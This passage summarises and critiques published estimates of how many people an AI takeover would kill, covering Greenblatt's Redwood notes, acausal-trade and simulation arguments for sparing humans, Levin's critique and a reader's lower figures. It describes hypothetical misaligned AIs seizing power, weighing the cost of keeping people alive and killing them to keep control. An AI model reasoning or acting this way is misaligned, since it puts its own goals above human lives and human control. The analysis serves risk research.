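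Christiano mentions the stranger possibility that people who survived somewhere else might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people if it cared about the reward. Soares calls evidential cooperation "mumbojumbo", though he had not written out his objections at the time.

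All these schemes need a buyer who cares about humans and will outbid everyone who wants something else. A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might prefer to store people as data, because it could later sell copies to more kinds of buyers. Greenblatt replied that the main drawback of keeping people alive instead is a short delay at the beginning, and that buyers who cared about humans would probably care about what humans wanted.

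Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35 per cent, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at about 75 per cent, provided that it took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84 per cent. On his assumptions the figure would be lower, because of those conditions and because, as he agrees, the two chances are linked. For example, he would lower both if he learned that humans don't care much about saving other humans.

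### Greenblatt's estimates

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and has about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, describes them as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He defines a takeover as AI systems that are seriously at odds with their developers' intentions seizing effectively all power by means other than honest deals with people. He also counts someone as dead if an AI rewrites their personality or copies their brain into a computer against their wishes, unless they would accept it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover leaves everyone dead in this sense within 300 years.

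| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Killing people to gain or keep power | not given; kills 25% of people on average | 5% |
| An AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% |

The figures for killings during the takeover assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that this motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs or never acts on the motive. That leaves a 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 per cent, chance that people survive the AI's industrial expansion. He raises this a little because some AIs might care a lot about keeping people alive, and others might not want to expand quickly.

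Survival on these terms does not have to include a habitable Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters. Feeding 8 billion people by lamplight would take at least 8 × 10^13 W, or 0.8 per cent of the power of an industry that used 10^16 W. If that industry doubled every year, the total delay from diverting this much power would be

0.008/ln 2 ≈ 0.012 years,

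or about four days, because the share shrinks as the industry grows. Building the shelters and moving everyone into them would add to the delay, and Greenblatt guesses less than a month in total. He thinks leaving the Earth intact would cost less than three years and probably less than one. Three years would put about half a billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

Greenblatt based his estimate for killings during the takeover partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule and trading partners who will not impose sanctions, while an AI with robots might need neither. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better by building up power slowly. In later comments he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion, giving it about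 a 35 per cent chance of killing more than half of humanity or doing something as bad.

### Levin's estimate

Levin criticized these estimates in 2026, arguing that an AI takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. If people saw the oceans begin to boil, he argues, they would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths low for a long time, but if they collapse, deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board. He also expects some dangerous AIs to be irrational, so they might not spare people even if doing so took few resources.

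Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These estimates include the possibility that no takeover happens. If a takeover does happen, he expects it to kill about 89 per cent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

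The 89 per cent appears to assume that every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of people. If takeovers make up the 29 and 8 per cent, and those in the smaller group kill half of humanity on average, the result is

(29 + 4)/(29 + 8) ≈ 89 per cent.

If another 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers with hardly any deaths, the figure would fall to about 70 per cent.

The comparison with plane crashes is also weak, because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people are spread around the world and differ in how well they can protect themselves. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI that deliberately sets out to kill, because it could hunt down survivors, which a plague does not do.

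### Disagreements that physics could settle

Better physics and engineering estimates would change these probabilities much less than better knowledge of an AI's motives. If sparing people delayed an AI's expansion by 80 years instead of a month, the AI would lose a thousand times as many galaxies, but still only about 1.5 × 10^-8 of those it could reach. If each AI devoted a fixed share of its resources to each of its goals, the longer delay would change the outcome only for AIs willing to give up between 1.5 × 10^-11 and 1.5 × 10^-8 of their resources for people.

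Assumptions about the AI's motives change the estimate far more. In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, one reader accepted much of his reasoning but gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. The reader allowed about 1 per cent for concern acquired in training, 1 per cent for trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. If 12.5 per cent, the midpoint of the reader's range, replaces the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to about 10.

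Engineering matters most if several AIs compete, because how far an AI would fall behind by protecting people then depends on how fast their industries grow. An AI that paused for a month would fall slightly behind its rivals if industry doubles every few years, but far behind if it doubles every few weeks. Whether the rivals could agree to pause together would again depend partly on their goals.
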